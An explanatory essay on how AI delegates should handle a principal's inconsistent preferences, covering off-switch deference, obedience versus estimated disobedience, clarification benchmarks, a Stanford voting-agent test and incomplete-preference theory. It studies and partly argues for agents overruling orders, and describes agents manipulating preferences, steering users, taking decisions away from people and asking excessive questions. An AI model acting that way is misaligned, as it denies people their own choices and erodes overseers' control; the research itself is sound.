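| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
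|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is worthwhile only if the principal makes mistakes less often than the agent would. An overconfident agent will therefore overrule people who know better. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making an agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies, because it then becomes less useful. They give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have the final say.

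They also work out the case of a noisily rational person. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, then:

gain from deferring = variance of the agent's beliefs × how strongly her decision responds to U − |average of U| × chance that she overrules the agent

The subtracted term is what the agent would lose if she decided at random. If her decision doesn't depend on U, the other term is zero and the agent can't gain by deferring.

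How an inconsistent principal affects this argument depends on the kind of inconsistency. Random noise weakens it least. If errors are independent, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so the 6–20% of changed answers that Keswani and colleagues found imply error rates of about 3% to 11%. At an 11% error rate, deferring in the example is still worth 4.9, well above 2, but an agent that was 90% confident would overrule her.

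A predictable bias is worse. On payday, Dana will tell the agent to spend her bonus whether or not saving it would be better for her, so her answer gives the agent no information about U. The agent would learn more by asking on another day.

If Dana's answer changes with the wording of the question and she stands by both answers, there may be no fixed U for her to judge, in which case e has no meaning. The agent can still defer to her, but whoever words the question largely decides her answer.

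The calculation also goes wrong when Dana can't compare the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because she may choose differently next time. The agent could wrongly infer a high error rate and stop consulting her about the questions that only she can settle. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this mistake.

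These figures measure only outcomes. Someone who thinks Dana has a right to decide how she votes would want the agent to defer even if e were above 0.4. The figures also depend on her checking what the agent proposes, but users rarely correct their agents.

### When obedience costs the principal

An agent that always does what Dana orders will carry out her mistakes too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a fully obedient robot with one that estimates what its owner wants from all her orders so far and then takes the action that looks best. If its model of her preferences and errors is correct, the estimating robot does better on average than the obedient one, unless she never errs, in which case it does equally well. If Dana has ordered the quietest appliance nine times and then orders a very loud one, the estimating robot may conclude that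 she clicked the wrong box.

The agent can gain from its own judgment only by sometimes disobeying. If the principal makes more mistakes, using its own judgment helps more in the long run, but the agent learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are less informative.

These results assume that the agent knows which features of the options matter to her. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that tracked too many features or too few. Robots with irrelevant extra features still outperformed a fully obedient robot, but those that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and their owners could have done better with an obedient one. For example, an agent that tracks only price and noise might replace the slim washing machine Dana ordered with a quieter one that doesn't fit in her cupboard.

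The agent can sometimes detect that it is missing a feature. Suppose price and noise rise in equal steps across three machines. No fixed weights on price and noise can make the middle machine the single best choice, so if Dana orders it, something else probably matters to her. Milli and colleagues built a test on this idea, in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its estimate of the person's preferences from a single order would have led it to the action ordered. Unless the actions nearly always match, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

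They conclude that agents should err towards obedience for now but eventually learn when to disobey. That advice suits a delegate that votes on school bonds, because the delegate almost certainly doesn't know all of Dana's reasons.

### Choosing what to ask

Asking can help the agent avoid both a bad order and a bad guess, but every question takes some of Dana's time. A common method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, a measure Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. Information gain is how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. The agent doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages the gain over the possible answers, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) explains.

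Suppose the agent has four equally likely explanations for Dana's votes against emissions disclosure. The proposals may have demanded too much, burdened small suppliers or come from activists she distrusts, or she may have turned against disclosure altogether. The agent then has 2 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that separates two explanations from the other two removes 1 bit, while a question that tests a single explanation removes 0.81 bits on average.

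Inconsistency makes questions much less useful. If Dana gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the better question removes only 0.28 bits of uncertainty. Some methods assume that a person has a definite yes or no answer to every question. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes this assumption as unsuitable for vague preferences.

Information gain also doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. If all four explanations would lead Dana to vote the same way on the seventh proposal, the agent doesn't need to know which is right. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes choosing questions by how much the answer should improve the result, minus the burden of asking. In the earlier example, if Dana always answers correctly, asking raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so the question is worth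 asking if the burden on her is less than 4. If she errs 30% of the time, the burden must be less than 1.

Their method also includes the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. If Dana can easily cancel the order, an agent could order a washing machine without asking her, but it should be more willing to ask before casting a vote that she can't take back.

### What a contradictory answer should change

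An agent that treats every answer as certain can't handle contradictory answers, because no set of preferences fits them all. One solution is to allow a fixed share of the answers to be wrong, as *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) does. If Dana has made 40 comparisons and the share is 10%, the agent keeps every set of preferences that agrees with at least 36 of them.

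An agent can instead use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities after each answer. If Dana answers wrongly 20% of the time, a yes makes the odds that she supports a measure four times higher. A later no divides those odds by four, returning them to their starting value.

But the agent has also learned something about Dana's reliability. Suppose it initially thought her error rate was equally likely to be 5% or 30%. At those rates, she would contradict herself on a repeated question 9.5% or 42% of the time, respectively. After one contradiction, the agent should consider the higher rate 82% likely. Its overall estimate of her error rate rises from 17.5% to about 25%, which makes deferring to her less valuable.

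That update is wrong if the contradiction isn't an error. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes mistaken responses from preferences that depend on circumstances. Dana's choice of dinner depends on whether it's a work night or a weekend, so the agent should keep both answers and record the day for each. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) also considers the possibility that the agent's model can't represent the person's preferences. For instance, a model that gives each washing machine a single score can't represent her circular preferences among them.

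To tell these cases apart, the agent can repeat both questions in the same circumstances. Random errors should produce different conflicts each time. If Dana keeps giving the same two conflicting answers, the agent should question its model before concluding that she made a mistake.

### Language models that ask before acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied their method to language models. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants, weighs them against the conversation and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. On household tasks such as making an omelette, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about six percentage points better than always asking, but this advantage depended on examples from other users.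 The users in these tests were simulated. In the study's question-answering tests, models using a standard prompting method tended to ask for less clarification when set to reason for longer.

Agents often act without knowing the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through and let models either act or ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 95% of its responses in a shopping environment and 37% in a science environment.

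Newer models also ask few questions, and often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, each phrased by simulated users of different ages and backgrounds. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of attempts. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

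Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question barely changed the share of requirements it met, which went from 43% to 42%. On action tasks whose original instructions were complete, the share fell from 58% to 47% because the simulated user invented new constraints when asked. This is partly a fault of the simulation, but a real person with no settled view may also make up an answer, and the agent will record it as a preference.

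Models can also ask too much. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,320 puzzles about tasks such as scheduling meetings. A model had to act if some choice was acceptable under every remaining possibility, and otherwise ask a question or propose changing the constraints. GPT-6 Astra got 93% of these decisions right, but 303 of its 321 errors came on puzzles where it should have acted. The puzzles listed asking as an option, which may explain why the models overused it there and neglected it on the web. When the researchers spelled out the required answer format on a related set of puzzles, Astra handled 98% of matched pairs correctly, up from 77%.

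When an agent asks also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it later. On one set of tasks, models that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% if they never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. When models were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway. An agent shopping for Dana should therefore ask what she needs before it starts comparing machines, although it can ask about minor details later.

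### Ten shareholder votes at Stanford

The Stanford class in *Training AI to Govern for Us* tested a more open-ended kind of asking. Before the class, the thirty students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing the votes would serve as a test. Each student then talked to an AI interviewer about how they wanted to vote. The system saved their answers in a file and gave it to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which voted on the same ten proposals. A week later, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature.

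The students were free to choose how the interview worked, and the account describes five approaches:

- One student answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to the same topics, and asked for ten that would be hard for her.
- Another told Claude to challenge his values and make him defend them.
- A third gave five long answers that set out his reasoning, the evidence he trusted and the exceptions to his rules.
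- A fourth let Claude choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on issues they hadn't discussed.
- A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write a statement of her values from them.

On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. Two matched all ten, one for the student who asked for hard questions and one for the student who asked for a debate. According to the account, the chance of two perfect scores would be about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had guessed each vote by coin toss.

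The agents were already right 62% of the time, so a coin toss is too easy a comparison. At that rate, an agent has about a 0.8% chance of getting ten out of ten (0.62^10), and two or more of thirty such agents would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. The two perfect scores are therefore probably not pure luck, but they don't show that the interview methods worked. Nobody assigned the methods at random, and some students may have had more predictable views. The class plans to run repeated tests.

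The average is also hard to interpret. The class didn't compare the agents with a simple rule, such as giving every student the majority's vote. It also never asked students to vote again without an interview, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own votes. Some of the 38% mismatch may come from the students' inconsistency rather than the agents' mistakes.

### When the interviewer supplies the view

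The fourth student's agent told him that he didn't want to restrict companies, only to make them transparent. He had never said this, but he thought it was exactly right. His agreement doesn't show whether he had held the principle all along or adopted it on the spot.

Debate carries a similar risk. Claude's challenges may have helped the student work out what he already believed, but they may also have talked him out of it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often gave way to a little persuasion. An assistance game with fixed preferences can't represent this problem, because it assumes that a question reveals what a person wants without changing it.

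In the Stanford test, students voted before their interviews, so Claude couldn't have influenced those votes. But if an interview changed a student's mind for good reasons, the test counted the agent as wrong for voting according to the student's new view. A better test would have students vote before the interview, right after it and again some weeks later, and would randomly assign some of them to have no interview. If the interviewed students moved towards Claude's own positions and the others didn't, Claude probably supplied some of the views it recorded.

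Dana's agent can take simpler precautions. It can ask for her view before it offers any arguments, accept "I don't know" as an answer, and keep her words separate from its summary of them. When she agrees with a principle it suggested, it can record that the suggestion came before her agreement, then wait a week and ask her about a concrete case without repeating the principle.

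## Acting only where the principal's preferences agree

Under the first four rules, the agent acts on one best estimate of what Dana wants or what would serve her. Under the fifth, it leaves her conflicting preferences unresolved and makes a change only if all of them favour it. It doesn't invent a ranking for the remaining options.

### Ranking options by what she never chooses

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, gave this idea a precise form. They wanted to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict, without guessing at true preferences behind the choices. Their rule is:

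x ranks above y if she never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed

Framing covers anything about the situation that may affect Dana's choice but shouldn't count in judging the result. Bernheim and Rangel's examples include how someone presents the options, the time of the choice, a "status quo" label and a prominent default. To separate framing from the options, they suggest asking what changes when somebody else makes the decision. If an agent buys Dana a red car, the car is still red, so its colour is part of the option. But it is no longer true that Dana chose the car on payday, so the timing is part of the framing.

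Suppose Dana's agent is comparing three health insurance plans and knows what she picks when they are described in two different ways. One description stresses the monthly premium, and the other stresses what the plan pays if she falls seriously ill.

| Plans on offer | Premium wording | Payout wording |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | C |
| A and C | A | C |
| A, B and C | A | C |

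Dana never chooses plan B when plan A is available, so if she now has B, the agent may move her to A. Her choices between B and C and between A and C change with the wording, so the agent must leave those pairs unranked. If she now has C, the agent has no grounds for changing her plan.

This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, and someone offered Dana all three. Whichever she picked, she would have passed up an option that ranked above it, which the rule forbids. A money pump therefore can't exploit the ranking. This holds only if the agent knows what she picks from all three. If it has seen her choose only between pairs, as with her washing machines, a cycle can remain. If she then picks A from all three, C no longer ranks above A, and the cycle disappears.

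Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice, by treating an option Dana would pick as worse than something else on offer. An agent that ranks B and C must therefore treat one of her two answers as wrong.

### How little the rule may rank

Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their ranking can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely. If different wordings produced unrelated rankings, the rankings from two wordings would agree on half of all pairs, those from five would all agree on about 6%, and those from ten on 0.2%. Rankings from real wordings probably agree much more often. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their ranking approaches the standard one as the conflicts become small.

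Random errors are a bigger problem for an agent, because a single slip is enough to make "never" false. If Dana clicks the wrong plan 5% of the time, she has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 comparisons of A and B without a slip. An agent could disregard any choice she makes less than 10% of the time. The argument against cycles would still work for up to ten options, because she has to pick one of them and their chances can't all be below 10%. But the agent would then be deciding which of her choices were errors.

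The rule also needs choices to compare, and Dana hasn't made any on a new ballot measure. The agent would first have to predict how Dana would vote under each wording, then check whether its predictions agree. Some of the conflicts it found would come from errors in those predictions.

Even with full information, the rule may not settle a basic question. Suppose Dana buys strawberry jam when the shop stocks only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it stocks thirty. Bernheim and Rangel, who use a similar example, would count both buying strawberry jam and buying nothing as possible best choices when there are thirty flavours, so her shopping agent still wouldn't know whether to buy jam.

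An agent can rank more pairs if it leaves out some of Dana's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which a person misunderstood what was on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. If a short quiz showed that Dana had misread the payout wording, the agent could drop her answers to it. Her answers to the premium wording would then rank A above B and B above C.

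This is a narrow form of correcting for mistakes. It requires evidence that she misunderstood something, not just a belief about what she truly wants. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that she could settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count, because that choice would have its own framing too.

### Several utility functions instead of one

Wording isn't the only source of conflict. Dana might read a perfectly neutral description of the plans, care about both cost and protection, and have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. One way to represent such incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, which must all agree before one option ranks above another:

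x ranks above y if u(x) > u(y) for every utility function u in the set

| Plan | Utility for cost | Utility for protection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

A beats B on both, while C beats A and B on one and loses to them on the other. This result matches the ranking from the two wordings. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two approaches always give the same result if she chooses consistently within each framing and any set of options can appear under any framing.

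To put all three plans on one scale, the agent would have to weight the two functions. With equal weights, A scores 7, C scores 6 and B scores 5. With three quarters of the weight on protection, C scores 7.5, A scores 6.5 and B scores 4.5. No weights put B above A, but the choice between A and C depends on the weights, which Dana never gave.

Leaving B and C unranked doesn't mean she likes them equally. A $10 discount on C would make her prefer it if she liked both equally, but probably won't if she can't compare them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An agent that scored both options on one scale would push this person towards one of them before they had formed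 a preference.

### The argument that safe agents need incomplete preferences

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that a safe agent must be uncertain about what its principal wants and able to represent incomplete preferences. Their argument extends the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, do nothing or defer to a person.

If an agent is certain what Dana wants and thinks she sometimes makes mistakes, it never gains by deferring to her. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, software that kept a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

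Even a rational person looks error-prone when she is forced to choose between options she can't compare. Suppose Dana's weights on cost and protection shift a little each time she has to choose between B and C. With half the weight on cost, C beats B by 6 to 5, but with 70% on cost, B beats C by 5.4 to 4.8. An agent that is certain of a single utility function for her will treat these reversals as errors and never defer to her.

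If the principal can decline to rank the options, the agent can keep both utility functions in its model of her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if she is also rational, no alternative to deferring does better under every utility function. In one of their examples, software recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 simulated choices in which the person could keep more than one option.

This guarantee is weaker than the original one, in which deferring to a perfect judge was at least as good as anything else. Acting at once may also be unbeaten, in which case the theory doesn't determine which to choose. If Dana has incomplete preferences and also makes real errors, the answer depends on the case. The proofs show that one kind of agent fails, but they don't rule out every other design. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also favour incomplete preferences, accept that an agent with complete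 ones might be made safe in other ways.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a separate safety argument about the agent's own preferences rather than Dana's. An assistant that tries to maximise its total reward across all her requests has a reason to steer her towards requests that are easy to satisfy. It would have no such reason if it ranked outcomes within each task but did not rank one series of tasks against another. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed a similar design for agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

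### What to do with an unranked pair

The simplest policy is to leave things as they are. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person keeps the status quo unless the agent's proposal is better. This prevents an agent from making changes that Dana's preferences don't support, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chose the starting point. Two people with identical preferences could keep different plans for years because one employer enrolled its staff in A and another in C. Bernheim and Rangel count a status quo label as framing, so if an agent always keeps the default, framing determines the outcome wherever Dana's preferences leave it open.

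A vote may not have a neutral default, since abstaining also affects the result. If the agent follows the company's recommendation instead, it lets the managers decide Dana's vote.

The agent can also ask her, if there is time. It should record her answer as a decision, not as a preference it has discovered. If she picks C over B today, the agent can buy C without concluding that C ranks above B.

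Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the agent's role can supply the missing guidance. They accept a single scale for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost. A general assistant will also meet choices that people can't reduce to one scale, and preferences that change. They would have it follow the standards of a good assistant, which they describe as follows:

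- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another.
- When options seem incomparable, it helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best.
- It respects the values behind her requests and lets them develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people too, and may refuse to help her harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally want it. Their ratings teach the chatbot a standard for its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a stake in such standards should help set them.

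For the insurance plans, an agent following this standard would explain how B and C differ and let Dana choose, which is sensible. But the standard suits an adviser better than a delegate. When Dana is unreachable and the vote closes on Friday, an agent can't both cast her vote and stay neutral. A standard for AI delegates would have to specify what the agent does then, such as abstain and tell her. Whoever wrote that standard would influence a great many votes, though not in favour of any particular side.

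### Modelling the reasons behind a preference

A ranking records which options Dana prefers but not why, and her reasons might show which of two options she prefers in some cases where her choices don't. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need "thick models of value", which describe what people care about and how those values fit together. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. A written list of values can include reasons, but it leaves too much open to interpretation. An AI told only to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers.

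A thick model restricts what can count as a value but leaves open which values a person should have. It might accept only things she considers part of living well, which would exclude wealth if she wants it only as a means to other things. It might require that a value relate to situations she has faced, or check whether it still seems good from several points of view. It might also record when one value improves on others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact could decide that both matter as forms of respect, and use respect to judge when to put one first.

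Suppose Dana explains that she wants insurance so that her family won't lose their home over one hospital bill. If only plan C would cover such a bill, she has a reason to choose C over B under either wording. The agent could point this out and ask whether she agrees.

Edelman and colleagues describe an early method of this kind, called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed people about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflecting, they considered whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation, and software combined these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89%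 agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That figure shows that people accepted the procedure, but not that an agent could use the values to make decisions they would endorse. Edelman and colleagues list that as an open question and call thick models "still mostly theoretical". The method also uses a language model as the interviewer, which could suggest values to people instead of drawing out their own, as the Stanford interviews might have done.

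Edelman and colleagues object to rules that exclude choices made under distorting conditions, because someone has to decide which conditions count, and can't do so from preferences alone. The objection applies only partly to Bernheim and Rangel, because their basic rule can keep every choice and leave more pairs unranked when choices conflict. But they still have to decide what counts as framing, and they accept that different people may decide this differently. A thick model requires more of these judgments, but they are open enough for Dana to dispute.

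### Trades that leave the principal worse off

Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to make trades that leave the person worse off. Suppose Dana has plan A and an insurer offers to swap it for C. Her preferences don't rank the two, so an agent that treats unranked swaps as acceptable may agree. The insurer then offers to swap C for B. Her preferences don't rank these either, so the agent may agree again. Dana now has B, which is worse than A on both cost and protection. If B were instead just A with a higher premium, she would be paying more for the plan she started with.

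Her preferences contain no cycle, and she never prefers the swap she is offered, as she would in a money pump for cycles. The agent could have refused either swap. Gustafsson still uses this type of argument to claim that rational preferences must be complete, and his arguments for other requirements, including transitivity, rely on completeness.

An agent that swaps plans only when all of Dana's preferences favour the change would refuse the first offer, so it is safe from this series of offers. It also keeps whatever default it inherits. An agent that follows Dana's instructions on unranked pairs is more exposed, because the payout wording could lead her to ask for C and the premium wording could then lead her to ask for B.

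Thornley replies, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, that an agent should refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still swap A for C. When the insurer offers B, the agent sees from its record that it gave up A, and refuses because B ranks below A. Dana ends up with C, which is not worse than A by her own preferences. Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule for sequential choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

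The remaining dispute is about whether an agent's past should affect what it may rationally choose now. Gustafsson accepts the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's policy violates this principle, because an agent that holds C and could swap it for B must refuse if it once gave up A, but may accept if it started with C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this conflict counts against the principle. For an AI delegate, remembering past offers seems worthwhile if it avoids a sure loss, since software can easily keep a record of them.

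The policy has practical drawbacks. If Dana uses one agent for insurance this year and another next year, the second agent needs the first one's record. After the first swap, the agent also behaves as if she preferred C to B, although she never did. That apparent preference comes from the order in which the insurer chose to make its offers. An insurer that earns more from C can still move her to C by offering it first, but it can't then move her on to B.

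## Can behaviour show what an inconsistent person wants?

An agent that corrects Dana's choices has to decide which of them were mistakes, unlike an agent that acts only where her preferences agree. Correcting her makes sense only if she has a preference behind her conflicting choices and the agent can tell it apart from her errors. A proof from computer science casts doubt on whether the agent can do this, and experiments in psychology and economics suggest that there may sometimes be no preference to find.

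### A dieter who eats the cake

Suppose Dana plans to diet. When she orders the week's food she picks fruit over cake, but whenever there is cake on the table she eats it. Her agent has watched her for years and predicts both choices perfectly. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Fruit more than cake | Orders what she wants, but at the table eats whatever treat is in front of her | Keep cake out of the house |
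| Guilt | Cake more than fruit | Eats what she wants at the table, but orders what she thinks she ought to eat | Order cake |
| No mistake | Fruit when ordering, cake when it is on the table | Always does what she wants | Change nothing |

All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so the agent can't choose between them by watching her for longer, even though most people would probably pick temptation.

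### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. In their notation, a planner p turns a person's reward function R into a policy π, which lists what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is enough to prove this. For example, Dana might want only to collect stamps, but have a planner that makes her order fruit and eat cake.

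Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows π completely, so more data can't resolve the ambiguity. Changing the scale of the rewards does no harm, but this ambiguity leaves reward functions that conflict on everything. Whatever the agent does, its shortfall from the best result will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with Dana's behaviour.

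They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. Here the missing assumption is about how Dana makes mistakes.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

A planner that ignores what Dana wants seems contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation of Dana's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three "degenerate" explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few instructions:

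- Dana wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- Dana gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the highest reward.
- Dana gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

An agent that believed the person wanted nothing could do anything. If it believed that everything she does is what she wants, as in the no-mistake explanation of the cake, it would keep her behaviour as it is. If it believed that her behaviour always earned her the lowest reward, it would try to stop her from doing what she normally does.

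The same trick works on sensible explanations. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner minimises reward wherever it used to maximise it, the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is also about as simple, because a program that finds the lowest number is about as long as one that finds the highest. The guilt explanation is a reversal of this kind, which swaps Dana's ranking of fruit and cake and moves her mistake from the table to the order. Simplicity therefore gives the agent almost no reason to hide the cake rather than buy it.

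Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. Even if the reasonable explanation is complicated, it would be about as short as the degenerate ones if the shortest program for Dana's behaviour has to reproduce her actual goals and weaknesses. Reasoning like theirs would also count against the laws of physics, since anyone can replace them with a "law" that lists every event. But even if this objection succeeds, the reversed explanation remains about as simple as the reasonable one.

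The theorem doesn't affect an agent that mirrors Dana, because such an agent needs only π and would order fruit and serve cake as she does. An agent needs to separate Dana's wants from her errors only if it intends to improve on what she does. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them and attributing preferences to satisfy them.

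### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the agent needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They argue that it can't get these from observation alone, but they don't conclude that the task is hopeless.

The agent can choose between explanations of Dana's behaviour by making two assumptions. If it assumes that the distance to the cake doesn't change how much she wants it, it can rule out the explanation that she makes no mistake. If it also assumes that she judges food better before it is in front of her, temptation explains her behaviour better than guilt. But her behaviour can't confirm either assumption, and someone who thinks that people forget how good cake is until they see it would assume that she judges food better once it is in front of her.

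Some assumptions about what counts as a mistake are hard to dispute. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of companies that sell the same energy at different prices. Consumers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated. It seems fair to call this a mistake, because price ranks the suppliers in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes.

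In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars over healthy ones such as apples more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of day when people choose seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week. But as Infante and colleagues point out, that doesn't tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

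### Using other people's judgments and the principal's own words

An agent could take its assumptions from people in general. People judge one another's mistakes and often agree, as many did about the walks Evans and colleagues showed them. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A system that copied these judgments would handle many everyday cases, such as when someone walks to a shop that has closed.

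An agent that relied on popular judgments about what a person wants would do worse where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answers to Allais's lottery problems were rational, and some changed their minds after an experimenter argued for the other side. Popular judgments could also be unfair to an unusual person. If most observers believe that dieters really want to diet, the agent will keep cake from someone who started the diet only to please her doctor.

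Dana can also tell the agent what she wants, but speaking is behaviour too, and it can have more than one explanation. If she says she regrets eating the cake, she may have given in to temptation, or guilt may be making her say what she thinks she ought to say. Suppose the agent considers the two explanations equally likely, and expects her to express regret 90% of the time if it was temptation and 60% of the time if it is guilt. Her regret then raises the probability of temptation only from 50% to 60%. Hearing it again adds little if the same guilt would make her repeat it.

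Dana's statements about how she chooses may help more. If she says she eats whatever is in front of her, even food she doesn't enjoy, the agent can check whether she finishes the stale biscuits at work. What she does is evidence about her planner if she makes the same kind of mistake with biscuits as with cake. But her account of her own errors may be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often miss their own biases, and that the order of questions can change how they judge their values.

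Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he does. She would call in either case, so the call alone doesn't show which goal she has. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. Even then, a reader would have to know what the parts of the code stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

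An agent that becomes confident in its assumptions and thinks Dana pursues her own goals badly can also increase its estimate of her reward by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a robot should sometimes disobey. The agent may even gain by changing what she does and then counting the new behaviour as what she wanted, much as an advertiser might use a manipulative advert to make people buy a product and then conclude that they love it.

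### Preferences built during the question

All these replies assume that Dana already has a preference for the agent to find. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often form a preference while they answer. He borrows a comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. An agent that corrects mistakes treats Dana like the first umpire, as someone who reports a real value imperfectly. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best.

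In a 1990 study, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, a pattern called preference reversal. They added a third option, a sum of cash between the person's two prices. Suppose Dana chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. If she would rather have $4 in cash than the long shot, she has priced the long shot too high by the standard of her own choices. In the study, 90% of reversals arose because people valued the bets differently when setting prices than when choosing. The other 10% came from preferences that formed a cycle.

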